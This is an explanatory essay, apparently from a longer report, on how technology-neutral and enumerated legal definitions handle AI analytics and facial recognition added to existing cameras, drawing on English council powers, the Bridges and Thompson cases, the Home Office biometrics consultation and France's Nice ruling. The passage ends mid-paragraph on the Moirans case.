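# How technology-neutral legal definitions age when AI functions are added to existing sensors and software

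## Open and enumerated definitions, and how an approved system gains new functions

Laws on surveillance and data processing tend to outlast the equipment their drafters had in mind. Some drafters therefore use technology-neutral definitions, which describe a function, purpose or effect rather than a particular device or technique. Others list what the law covers and amend the list as new technologies appear. The choice matters more now that software can add functions to existing systems, because an authority can use a camera, telephone system or database approved years ago for something nobody considered at the time.

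Street cameras are the plainest case. Jacobs reports in *London Borough Revamps Security Network With Edge AI* that the London borough of Barnet had about 3,000 security cameras, of which only 15 to 20 were working before a recent upgrade. The council installed some new cameras and also bought an application that adds analysis to existing ones. According to Security World Market's *London's largest borough undergoes smart city transformation*, the older cameras, including those from other manufacturers, can now detect and count people and vehicles. Control-room staff can filter video by the attributes of what it shows, and the council plans to reuse the data for traffic management and urban planning. The system does not use facial recognition, but a camera that once gave a guard a picture now produces a searchable record of the people and vehicles that went past. The ICO, the UK's data protection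 regulator, describes the same change in *Video surveillance (including guidance for organisations using CCTV)*, saying that closed-circuit television (CCTV) is turning into AI-based systems that can process more sensitive kinds of personal data.

### Three ways in without a new camera

Many current cameras are small computers, and their makers sell them with functions that the buyer may leave off. Wilson and Dathan, in *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*, found that AI cameras on sale to British councils often come with facial recognition built in, alongside detection of weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour", and that users choose which functions to switch on. Through freedom-of-information requests, they counted 130 cameras with facial recognition enabled in Preston and 193 in North Tyneside. Neither council had consulted the public. A manufacturer's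 update can also add facial recognition to a camera that was installed without it. Passers-by cannot see which functions a camera has or uses, and councils have given inconsistent answers. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Wilson and Dathan that they did not. Wood (2026), in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*, describes police in Texas buying cameras capable of facial recognition while saying they have no plans to use it.

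Analysis can also happen downstream of the camera, which still sends its picture as before while a server or an add-on box examines the feed. Barnet's application analyses the footage on camera equipment at the edge of the network and sends back only metadata, short descriptions of what the footage contains. Officials there expect to save £600,000 over five years compared with a server-based system.

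A new function may also be added without changing any camera. A search tool can be run over all the images an authority has stored, including those taken before the tool existed. The Police National Database, through which British forces share intelligence, went live in 2011. It gained face search in 2013 and an upgrade in 2021, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. Forces now run around 25,000 face searches a month over some 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Someone photographed in a police station in 2012 could be in a face-search gallery a year later without being photographed again.

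### What the software does

Video analytics is software that detects, classifies, searches or matches people, objects or behaviour in camera images. A typical system marks the regions of the image that look like a person or a vehicle, labels them with details such as type and colour, and follows them from one frame to the next. It stores the labels with a time and a camera number, so operators can search the footage by searching the labels. Neil Thurlow, director of public protection at Hammersmith and Fulham, another London borough, told councillors that operators looking for someone in a red dress on King Street could enter that description and the network would find the person (Lynch, 2024, *Facial Recognition Ruled Out for Local CCTV Network*).

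Behaviour detection attaches labels to movements in the same way, but these labels are more doubtful. Documents behind the same borough's later plans mention slips and falls, vehicle tracking and "aggressive" behaviour, according to Big Brother Watch's *Council plans to wire AI surveillance into 500 CCTV cameras* (2026). The campaign group expects such a system to flag ordinary conduct. It opposes the scheme, but its worry is fair, because aggression, unlike a red dress, is an interpretation of the picture rather than a property of it.

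Face matching adds identification to a system's functions. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes how it works. The software finds a face in an image and turns its features into a facial template, a set of numbers that represents that face. It then compares the template with others in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and the system disregards any score below it. When a live system finds a score above the threshold, it generates what the College of Policing's *Terminology* calls an alert, which an officer must then assess.

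The same arithmetic has quite different uses. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* distinguishes unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison with the owner's face, from police work, where a computer checks one face against a list of known people. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a list of wanted people as they pass a camera. Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in a recorded image with a database after the event.

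The threshold does more than its dull name suggests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program behind the Police National Database's face search, using a reference set of about 180,000 images. The laboratory measured two rates. The true positive rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive rate, which the laboratory writes as FPIR(N, T), is the share of searches for people who are absent from a database of N images that nonetheless return somebody with a score above the threshold T. With no threshold at all, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. At 0.9 that success rate fell to 91.9%, and there were no false positives. At 0.8 false positives appeared, and they fell very unevenly: 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects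 and 5.5% for Black subjects. (Suppliers scale their scores differently, so the 0.6 that POST reports for some live systems cannot be set beside these figures.)

Police chiefs learned of the uneven errors in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the order lasted about a month. The share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. The threshold changed, but the photographs and the matching program stayed the same. A legal definition broad enough to cover face search will ordinarily cover it at either threshold.

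### Kinds of definition

Section 163 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, headed *Local authority powers to provide closed-circuit television*, contains the main kinds of wording. Under it, a council may take certain steps that it considers will promote "the prevention of crime or the welfare of the victims of crime", including providing "apparatus for recording visual images of events". That phrase is technology-neutral because it describes what the apparatus does, so it covers a tape machine from 1994, a networked digital camera and a drone.

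An open definition is broad enough to cover things that did not exist when it was drafted. Most technology-neutral definitions are open, but an open definition can still name a technology. Section 163, for example, lets councils arrange "any other description of" electronic communications network, which covers new kinds of network as long as they are electronic communications networks.

An enumerated definition lists what it covers, so anything new has to be added to the list. In section 163, "local authority", for England, "means a county council or district council", and the word "means" makes the list complete. By contrast, the same section provides that "vehicle" *includes* a vessel, aircraft or hovercraft, which only adds those items to the word's ordinary meaning. London boroughs, which English local-government law treats as a separate class of council, are not listed as local authorities,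 so on the face of the text a borough such as Barnet would need another source for its power to run cameras. Section 163 leaves such other powers intact.

The wordings have aged at different speeds. In the 1999 text of *Local authority powers to provide closed-circuit television*, one paragraph covered a "telecommunications system" that a council could run without a licence under an Act of 1984. Parliament had to rewrite that paragraph in its 2003 amendment to the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994*. It also replaced the words "telecommunications system" in the next paragraph, even though that paragraph was open. It left "apparatus for recording visual images" alone, and the phrase is still there. Drafters want this durability from neutral words. The drawback is that the spread of analysis software has given Parliament no textual reason to return to the section and consider what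 councils may do with the pictures.

The phrase still has a limit, because it covers recording and the section contains no word for analysis. A council can reply that subsection (2) allows it to "operate" the apparatus, and that running software on the pictures is part of operating a modern camera. An objector can answer that identifying a passer-by is a different and greater act than recording one, so a power to record does not include a power to identify. Either reading is arguable on the words alone. Much of the litigation over old powers and new software involves some version of this disagreement.

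### The layers of an authorization

The statute is only part of a camera's authorization, which has at least five layers: the power that lets the public body act, the definition of the equipment or activity, the stated purpose, the operator's written policy, and the vendor contract, which determines what the equipment can do and often who updates it. Legislators write the power and usually the definition. Officials write the policy and sign the contract, both of which can change in an afternoon.

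North Tyneside's cameras show how a new function can satisfy one layer of rules but not clearly satisfy another. The council is a metropolitan district, so section 163 gives it the power to use cameras. Its cameras record visual images, so they meet the definition. The vendor supplied facial recognition, so the contract is no obstacle. It is harder to show that every use fits the purpose section 163 requires. Wilson and Dathan obtained a document in which the council gives its reasons for using the cameras, which include searching for vulnerable people as well as detecting crime. A confused elderly person who has wandered from home is not, on that fact alone, a victim of crime. For that use the council would need to rely on another power or persuade a court that finding such people prevents crime. Section 163 helps somewhat, because the test is what the council itself considers will promote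 the purpose.

A council's policy can prohibit functions that the statute would allow. Carmarthenshire County Council, in Wales, has the same statutory power to provide cameras, but its *Corporate CCTV Policy* (2026) does not currently permit AI-based analytics or facial recognition. Any future use needs an impact assessment (a documented study of the risks to people's rights), an ethical review and formal approval from a named senior officer. The policy therefore contains a re-approval trigger (a rule specifying which changes to an approved system require a new decision) based on what the system does.

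Elsewhere, new hardware triggers the formal procedure. Richmond and Wandsworth Councils' *CCTV Code of Practice 2024* (2024) requires evidence, a business case and a steering group's backing for a proposal to add even one permanent camera. Its one-sentence clause on analytics allows all public-space and housing-estate cameras to "employ video analytics", for example to pick out colours or patterns in clothing. The clause sets no procedure for adding analytics, although the software could change what most of the two boroughs' 1,390 cameras do. Section 163 has a similar gap. A council must consult the chief officer of police before taking a "step" under it, but the steps are providing equipment and networks, and switching on a function in an existing camera is not obviously one of them.

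A policy is also easier to reverse than a statute. In July 2024 Thurlow told councillors in Hammersmith and Fulham that the borough's own network would not use facial recognition. In September 2025 the cabinet approved more than £3 million for a plan that included it, and no Act of Parliament had to change. The BBC's *Council to introduce facial recognition CCTV* describes live facial recognition at ten locations and AI for 500 existing cameras, which would allow retrospective face searches across the network. The live cameras were held up because the scheme needed the support of the Metropolitan Police. In August 2026 the council told Wilson and Dathan that the cameras were not yet operating.

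National guidance now addresses the gap directly. An August 2026 guide for local authorities to the *Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2026) counts "switching on" recognition technology on an existing system as misuse if there is no impact assessment or no operational requirement, the document that sets out the system's purpose and what it must be able to do. Councils must have regard to the underlying code but may depart from it if they give clear reasons. In September 2026, Peters (2026) reported in *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* that some councils across England wanted firmer rules, even as more councils adopted the technology.

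### Open or enumerated, empowering or protective

Broad wording can help or harm the people under the cameras, depending on what the provision does. In an empowering provision, which lets an authority do something, broad wording permits more conduct. In a protective provision, which restricts conduct or attaches duties to it, broad wording makes more conduct subject to those restrictions or duties. Either kind of provision can use an open or an enumerated definition, which gives four cases, each with its own result when a new function appears.

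| | Empowering provision | Protective provision |
|---|---|---|
| **Open definition** | The function comes within the power at once. Anyone who objects must go to court or to the legislature. | The function falls under the duty at once. Anyone who wants to escape the duty must seek an exemption. |
| **Enumerated definition** | The function stays outside the power until the legislature adds it. The authority must ask. | The function escapes the duty until the legislature adds it. The people affected must ask. |

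Under section 163, a council can buy a better camera without asking Parliament, and a resident who objects to what the camera now does has to take legal action. If the section had a closed list of permitted equipment, the council would have to wait for the new camera to be added to the list.

The effect is reversed in protective rules. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 applies its camera code to "surveillance camera systems", and under the 2026 guide that term includes facial recognition, drones, body-worn video and the dash cams on refuse lorries. New functions are therefore covered as they are added. But the same twelve principles apply to a bin lorry's rear-view camera and to a network that scans faces, and an operator with hundreds of trivial devices may come to treat compliance as paperwork.

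A protective rule that names a single technique does not cover similar ones. Thurlow's 2024 assurance ruled out facial recognition, but the same presentation included the search for the red dress. Clothing search does not usually reveal a name, but it can follow one person from camera to camera, which is much of what people fear from face search. Carmarthenshire's policy avoids the problem by covering systems capable of behavioural analysis or automated decision-making as well as biometric identification. Biometric privacy laws differ in the same way. Illinois protects a list of bodily identifiers, while the European Union's test is whether processing can uniquely identify a person. Scholars disagree about whether drafters should prefer technology-neutral wording.

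These are only starting positions, because a court may read an open power narrowly or a list broadly. European courts also have a particular reason to be wary of open powers.

### Foreseeability

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and where necessary in a democratic society for one of the aims the article lists. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that "in accordance with the law" requires more than a statute whose words can cover the interference. The law must also be accessible and foreseeable, meaning clear enough for people to tell, with legal advice if necessary, when a power may be used on them. It must limit officials' discretion enough to guard against arbitrary use, and the court expects more precision as the intrusion becomes more serious. A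 new function can therefore fall within the words of an open power and still be unlawful, because nobody reading those words could have foreseen the function or whom the authority would use it on. A statute need not name each device, and published codes and policies can supply the missing detail. Those documents can therefore affect whether a use is lawful, which the people who write them may not expect.

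A foreseeable legal basis is not enough on its own, as an early dispute over council cameras showed. *Broadcasting Closed-circuit Footage May Have Privacy Implications* (Goldberg, 1998) reports a High Court ruling of November 1997 that a council had acted lawfully in giving footage to the media to show how well its system worked. Family and friends had recognized a man in the pictures because his face was inadequately masked. The judge saw the risk to privacy and looked to codes of practice to deal with it until the Convention became part of domestic law. The man took his case to Strasbourg, where the European Court accepted in *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003) that section 163, together with a general local-government power, gave the disclosure a foreseeable basis in law. The Court still found that the disclosure was disproportionate and breached Article 8, because the council could have asked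 for his consent or masked his face properly.

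## England and Wales: live facial recognition under common-law police powers

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has used live facial recognition to scan faces in the street since 2016. Ten forces in England and Wales had used it by December 2025, as the Home Office noted in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). No Act of Parliament names the technology, whereas the council in *Peck* could point to a section of an Act that mentioned cameras. The forces rely on common-law powers, which come from the decisions of judges, and on data protection law, human rights law and policies that each force writes for itself. Ministers accurately call this a legal framework, and Big Brother Watch (2026) was also accurate when it told the same consultation that the technology had spread without any specific legislation.

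The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires police forces to have regard to its camera code, which covers new functions as forces add them. The list of systems in section 29 starts with closed-circuit television and number-plate recognition, then extends to "any other systems for recording or viewing visual images for surveillance purposes" and to systems that process or check the images. But the section is a safeguard and imposes only a light duty. It gives nobody the power to scan faces, so forces had to find that power elsewhere.

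### The power to use a photograph

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first challenge to live facial recognition after South Wales Police used it near him in 2017 and 2018. He was not on a watchlist, the list of people the police are looking for, and no officer stopped him. The Divisional Court, a High Court bench of more than one judge, ruled against him in 2019. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) went back over its reasoning when deciding the next challenge.

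Police officers owe the public a common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, and they may take the steps that appear to them necessary to do so. In *Catt* (2015), a case about a police database that included people at demonstrations, the Supreme Court held that officers may therefore obtain and store information, but not by "intrusive methods" such as entering private property or committing an assault. The Divisional Court concluded from this that officers may make reasonable use of anyone's photograph to prevent crime or find suspects. They need statutory authority to take fingerprints or a DNA swab, but not to film a street. The judges treated live facial recognition like filming because it involves no physical contact.

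If intrusion means physical contact or entry, a software upgrade will hardly ever be intrusive, however much it reveals, because the camera stays where it was. The common-law power also lists no equipment and describes no function that could exclude a new use. This makes it more open than section 163, which at least refers to recording. The power has also had little testing, since Bridges did not dispute it on appeal and the claimants in 2026 accepted it.

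### What the Court of Appeal found missing

Article 8 requires the use of a police power to be foreseeable, so having the power was not enough. The Divisional Court accepted that the scanning interferes with private life, unlike an ordinary police photograph taken in a public place, because the software extracts biometric data and checks it against the watchlist. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines biometric data by its capacity to identify a person uniquely. Deleting the data a moment later does not undo the interference. Still, the judges thought that the 2018 Act, the camera code and the force's own policies together gave people enough notice, and they saw no need for rules on which offences could put someone on a watchlist.

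The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020. It applied the rule that more intrusive measures need more precise law, and placed live facial recognition between two kinds of police database in intrusiveness: one holding photographs and intelligence notes, the other holding fingerprints and DNA. The technology was new and automated, and it processed sensitive data about large numbers of people, nearly all of them of no interest to the police.

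The judges then asked who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. They accepted as objective the force's categories of people suspected of an offence, people wanted on a warrant and vulnerable people, but found a further category, "other persons where intelligence is required", too uncertain and subjective. None of the force's documents contained criteria for locations. The camera code also lacked criteria for watchlists and did not specify what forces' policies should cover on locations. Data protection law was an important part of the framework but was not sufficient on its own.

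The protective rules had an open definition that covered live facial recognition immediately, but the duties they imposed were too general to control it. Individual officers could still choose whose faces to look for and on which streets.

The court held that local policies could supply the missing limits without new legislation, but it declined to draft them. It also found that the effect on Bridges had been negligible and therefore not disproportionate, adding that a small effect on one person does not become more serious because others experience it too. South Wales Police lost on two further points because its impact assessment was deficient and it had not done enough to check the software for bias. A force could correct all of these faults with its own paperwork. French judges, by contrast, ruled against adding algorithms to already authorized cameras in Nice.

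### The Metropolitan Police rewrites its policy

Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people in parts of London affected by violence, walked past live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The software matched him to his brother, who was the subject of a court warrant. Officers doubted the match but questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. That May, he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began legal action.

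The force published a new policy on 11 September 2024. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the change and reports that the force dropped broad watchlist categories, including "associates" of people already listed, and paid Thompson a settlement. The judges noted that the force had decided on a review in March, two months before the claim. But its chief accepted that the old wording could look more permissive than he intended.

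The claimants then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still left officers so much discretion that the reach of the power depended on their will and not on the law. They did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate. Holgate and Farbey held that breadth alone does not make a power unlawful, and that the test is whether rules prevent arbitrary decisions, which earlier judges had described as decisions made on whim, caprice or malice.

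They divided the policy into "why", "who" and "where" issues. The stated aims, which fall under "why", are wide because they include deterring crime as well as finding people. But officers may deploy the cameras only in one of three use cases, each with its own rules on "who" and "where".

| Use case | Who may be on the watchlist | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Crime hotspot** | Suspects in the types of offence named for that hotspot, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres |
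| **A. Missing-person hotspot** | All missing people the force is seeking | As for a crime hotspot |
| **B. Protective security operation** (critical infrastructure, or a public event with a likely threat) | Among others, people with terrorism convictions, suspects in offences that threaten public safety, people banned from the area | Within about 300 metres of the site or event, or at the nearest practicable point to its transport links |
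| **C. Specific intelligence** | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, some victims of serious crime | Where the intelligence indicates the person is likely to be |

In oral argument on the use cases, the claimants focused on crime hotspots. For each hotspot, the applicant must identify the main types of offending, and an authorizing officer must approve the selection. The eleven permitted types include theft, drugs, violence, fraud and criminal damage, so few common crimes are excluded.

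### The hotspot grid

Under the policy, a crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across. Its crime rate, or the speed at which crime there is rising, must be in the upper quartile for the local command unit, judged by crime data, intelligence or "operational experience". Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the force, said in evidence that it lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each with sides of 200 metres. It scores every hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, their harm on the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, and the number of days on which crimes occurred. The calculation also includes the scores of neighbouring hexagons, so an offence just over a boundary still counts.

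Because an upper quartile is a relative measure, it will include a quarter of the hexagons in every command unit, in the outer suburbs as well as the West End. A hexagon can qualify on either its crime rate or its rate of increase, so the share that qualifies could in theory approach a half. One hexagon covers about 0.10 square kilometres, but adding the 300-metre allowance around its edge brings the area to about 0.75. An isolated hotspot can therefore allow cameras on access routes across an area seven times its own size. The areas around neighbouring hotspots overlap, which reduces the total, but these figures give some support to Big Brother Watch's complaint that the force can use the cameras across the vast majority of the city.

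The High Court refused to admit expert reports that Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, had prepared for the claimants. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the reports addressed how far the policy reached, not whether it was lawful. On that approach, a policy can allow cameras in much of a city and still be foreseeable, as long as rules determine the places. The judges added that the number of passers-by is not a criterion, and that some quiet areas qualify while many busy ones do not.

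The claimants had a stronger argument about the phrase "operational experience". In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights condemned a stop-and-search power that officers could use on a hunch, and a judgement based on experience can easily amount to a hunch. Holgate and Farbey read the phrase as the knowledge of the force as a whole, applied alongside data and intelligence. As 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains, an area must still meet the quartile test, whatever experience suggests.

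The policy passed because its limits are cumulative. An officer must meet the rules on location, watchlist and purpose, apply in writing, and supply assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. The authorizing officer must refuse a disproportionate deployment and consider whether cameras might deter people from a lawful protest. A commander can stop the operation at any time. *AI and Policing*, a commentary on the legal blog Panopticon, concludes that detailed, careful policies make a public body's processes easier to defend.

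### What the ruling left alone

William Page, a law lecturer writing on the media-law blog Inforrm, notes that the challenge was narrow. The court did not consider whether the scanning was necessary, and the claimants barely pressed the argument that deployments fall more heavily on ethnic minority areas. They argued that the force had reused watchlists, citing two deployments with lists of identical size. The judges accepted that this might have happened but treated it as a question about how officers applied the policy.

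The force's later records leave that question open. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) includes four crime-hotspot sessions on 6 and 8 January, in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith, with watchlists of 16,834 to 16,846 entries. Lists built around each hotspot's own offences would ordinarily vary more. An innocent explanation is that London-wide categories, such as people wanted by the courts, may supply almost all the names. If so, the tailoring that impressed the judges makes little difference to who is on the lists.

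A longer watchlist also makes false matches more likely for people who are not on it. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's live system at a threshold of 0.6, about one face in 60,000 produced a false match against a list of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. The force has since raised the threshold to 0.64. It recorded 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and officers did not approach the person in four of those cases.

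Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the case.

### Fixed cameras in Croydon

The claimants asked the judges to consider the possible effects of permanent cameras and of live facial recognition on ordinary CCTV networks. Holgate and Farbey declined because "that would involve speculation". They relied on the Court of Appeal's remark in *Bridges* that courts need not consider hypothetical future uses.

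The Metropolitan Police had been piloting fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, since October 2025, three months before the hearing, and the judges mentioned the pilot in the same passage. According to Computer Weekly, the force said it chose Croydon because of its "status as a crime hotspot". The policy's rules on why, who and where are the same whether a camera is on a van or a lamp-post, so the same hexagons qualify for both.

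The policy has a re-approval trigger of a kind, since officers need authorization for each deployment at a particular place and time. Installing a fixed camera does not by itself allow them to run it all day. But the procedure the judges described has no separate step for deciding whether to install a camera permanently. Councillors in Croydon complained in April 2025 that the force had made that decision without engaging residents. The force has since promised engagement sessions and an evaluation, and says it has no current plans for permanent cameras elsewhere in London. Page argues that the force should amend the policy to deal with permanent systems.

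The pilot ran until March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The force also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. The fall in crime is weaker evidence for the cameras than the arrest count, because the Home Office gave no figures for comparable areas over the same months.

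Police also use operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer in the street uses a mobile app to check someone's face against the custody image database without taking them into custody. Two forces were using it by December 2025. The common-law power to make reasonable use of a photograph appears to cover the app as readily as the van. The Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy does not cover the app, because it governs cameras that search a crowd for people on a watchlist, whereas the app is for identifying someone the officer has already found. A force adopting the app would therefore need to write new rules for it but would not need new legislation.

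### The Home Office asks what a statute should cover

The Home Office began its consultation on 4 December 2025, eight weeks before the hearing. It conceded that Parliament's rules on DNA, fingerprints and photographs "have not stood the test of time", because they predate computers that can match faces quickly and accurately.

The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets out when police may take, keep and use fingerprints and DNA. The rules on facial images give officers more discretion and come without specific statutory oversight. That difference made sense when custody photographs were for witnesses to look at. Matching software now lets police use them much like fingerprints, but the less strict rules still apply.

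The existing rules are also hard to find. According to the Home Office, someone in Croydon who wanted to understand the legal basis for the cameras on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's policy, legal papers and impact assessments. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) supports the government's view that the framework does not give the police or the public enough confidence.

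The consultation paper sorts the technologies that a new law might cover into three classes. Biometric technologies match faces, fingerprints and DNA, and may come to match voices and irises. Inferential technologies analyse the body and its movements to work out what someone is doing or feeling. The paper's example is software on live CCTV that alerts a police station when a person repeatedly paces a known suicide spot. Object recognition finds things such as hats, bags and vehicles. The paper's example is a search of hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a suspect's jacket. Both examples use pictures from ordinary cameras, but a law limited to biometrics would not cover them, or the search for a red dress that Hammersmith and Fulham's councillors heard about.

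In Question 4, the Home Office asked the public whether the types of technology covered should be "flexible", so that others could be added later. The stated alternative was for Parliament to consider each new technology. This was in effect a choice between an open definition and one that lists each technology.

Several respondents wanted the law to cover a wide range of technologies. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked for a technology-neutral law, based on purpose and function, that would cover any tool police use to identify, classify, match, monitor or profile people, or to infer things about them. Liberty, the human rights organization, wanted all three classes included, with some caveats, because technologies that work differently can raise the same concerns. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both, warned against building the law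 around a narrow range of current technologies.

Others focused more on how the law would fit together. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposed putting general rules and safeguards in an Act and detailed rules in secondary legislation, which ministers can change faster than an Act. The ICO said in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection law must remain central.

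The common law probably explains why civil liberties groups would want a broad law rather than a vote in Parliament on every new tool. If the existing police power survives alongside the new Act, police could go on using unlisted technologies under *Bridges*, without the Act's safeguards, and a closed list would mostly benefit forces that did so. A closed list would make police wait for Parliament only if the Act also removed the common-law power to use unlisted technologies. Question 4 did not mention this, and the choice it offered means little until it is decided whether the Act would remove that power.

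### The government's answer

The government responded on 4 November 2026 with the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which promises a statute on biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies" for law enforcement and other public bodies. The statute will contain both powers and obligations, so covering a technology will give the police new permission to use it as well as giving the public new protection. One stated aim is to support the adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies. An independent body will monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology. The government also plans a statutory code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses.

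The law will require police use of facial recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate, with deployments only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. In 2019, Bridges's lawyers asked for a similar requirement of reasonable suspicion, or a real probability, that the people sought might be there, but neither court thought it necessary. The government's version is looser. With nearly 17,000 entries on a watchlist, an officer could believe that somebody on it might be in almost any busy part of London. How much the requirement restricts police will depend largely on whether the final wording requires belief about a particular person. The government is also paying to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

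William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He expects facial recognition to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones, and video analytics to radically change what traditional cameras can do. He understood that the government had committed to covering unforeseen technologies, and called it essential that Parliament be able to add to the framework. That would be a flexible list under Parliament's control, a third option that question 4 did not offer.

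Webster also listed what the response had left out, including who would judge "the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications" and how much of the oversight would be in the Act itself. He wrote on 17 November 2026, when the government had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

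## France: the Nice ruling against adding algorithms to authorized cameras

French towns film their streets under a statute, so unlike police in England, they never had to argue that a judge-made power covers a new technology. The statute regulates cameras in some detail but does not cover analysis software. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, concluded from this gap that permission to film a street does not include permission to analyse the images with an algorithm.

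### The camera rules of 1995

The rules are now in the Internal Security Code, but their core comes from a law of 21 January 1995. Article L. 251-2 lets public authorities run "video-protection systems" on public roads for purposes that include protecting public buildings, recording traffic offences, preventing terrorism, and preventing attacks on people and property in places particularly exposed to them. The article lists the permitted purposes, but its term for the equipment is about as neutral as the British "apparatus for recording visual images".

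An authority also needs a permit for every installation from the prefect, who represents the State in each French department and must first hear a departmental commission. The permit lasts five years, can be renewed, and sets how long the operator may keep recordings, up to a month. Midy (2026), in *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants*, sets out these rules for the National Assembly's law committee. He notes that the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, accepted the 1995 scheme on condition that it came with safeguards for individual liberty.

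The five-year limit requires re-approval on a fixed schedule, so a town that adds software in the second year has no renewal due until the fifth.

### Parked cars outside schools

Nice applied an algorithm called "school entrance intrusion zone" to images from its street cameras. It looked continuously for vehicles parked illegally in front of schools during opening hours and alerted the municipal police when it found one. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, inspected the city's premises in April 2023. In November 2024 its president ordered the city to submit an impact assessment and ask for the authority's opinion. In its opinion of 15 May 2025, the CNIL found that the legislation in force did not permit the school program. Nice asked the Conseil d'État to quash that part of the opinion.

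The judges in the Conseil d'État's *Municipality of Nice* (2026) began with two articles of the code. Article L. 251-1 treats video-protection systems as processing of personal data, subject to the code itself, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the French data protection act of 1978. Article L. 251-2 lists the purposes. The judges then described the school program as a processing operation of its own, which takes images from an authorized system, detects a vehicle and sends an alert, and asked whether anything authorized it. They held that Article L. 251-2 permits video surveillance of public roads but, "in the absence of any express provision", does not authorize algorithms that analyse the images systematically and automatically. No other provision did so. The French original, *Commune de Nice* (2026), is blunter and refers to the code's "silence".

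The city lacked permission to analyze the footage with an algorithm. Its purpose does not seem to have been the problem, since recording traffic offences is on the list of permitted purposes and an officer could have watched the same screens for the same cars. The judges did not ask how intrusive the program was.

Nice also argued that its program was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which imposes stricter requirements on such systems. The judges replied that this would make no difference even if true. The high-risk rules are protective, so falling outside them does not authorize a city to use a system.

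### Why silence counted as a refusal

The decision does not explain why the law's silence on adding algorithms should be read as a prohibition. Judges in other countries have read similar silence as permission. Three arguments support the Conseil d'État's reading, but only the first is clearly grounded in the text of the decision.

The argument from data protection law is that if each processing operation by a public authority needs a legal basis, a permit for one operation does not cover a second one that uses its output. The judges quoted article L. 251-1 and treated the school program as separate processing, which fits this argument, although they did not state it explicitly.

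In a July 2022 position paper on "augmented" cameras, its term for cameras with video analytics, the CNIL argued that adding such software changes the nature of a video system and is more than a technical improvement. On that view, a prefect who authorized the original camera did not authorize the system with the software added.

The remaining argument is an inference from a special law Parliament passed in 2023, which allowed algorithmic analysis of camera images for a limited time, at certain events and under many conditions. If the 1995 rules already allowed any town to analyse its images, that law would have been pointless, and its conditions would have bound only the authorities that chose to use it. The Conseil d'État did not mention the 2023 law. It may have been right not to rely on it, because a government can ask for express powers out of caution, and what Parliament believed in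 2023 does not determine the meaning of a text from 1995. But the belief that existing rules did not allow such analysis was widely shared. Two days before the ruling, Midy, who wants more algorithmic analysis, told his fellow deputies that the law allowed live analysis of public spaces only as an experiment.

Under the ruling, an openly worded power works almost like a closed list that includes filming but not analysis. A town cannot fix the omission by improving its policy, the way South Wales Police could after *Bridges*, and must wait for Parliament to authorize analysis.

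### Moirans: a program nobody had approved

A year earlier, a lower court had dealt with software that searched recordings. In April 2017 the prefect authorized Moirans, a town in the Isère department in south-eastern France, to run 55 cameras at 27 sites. At the end of 2018 the town chose to install BriefCam, a commercial video-analysis program, and put it into service during 2019.

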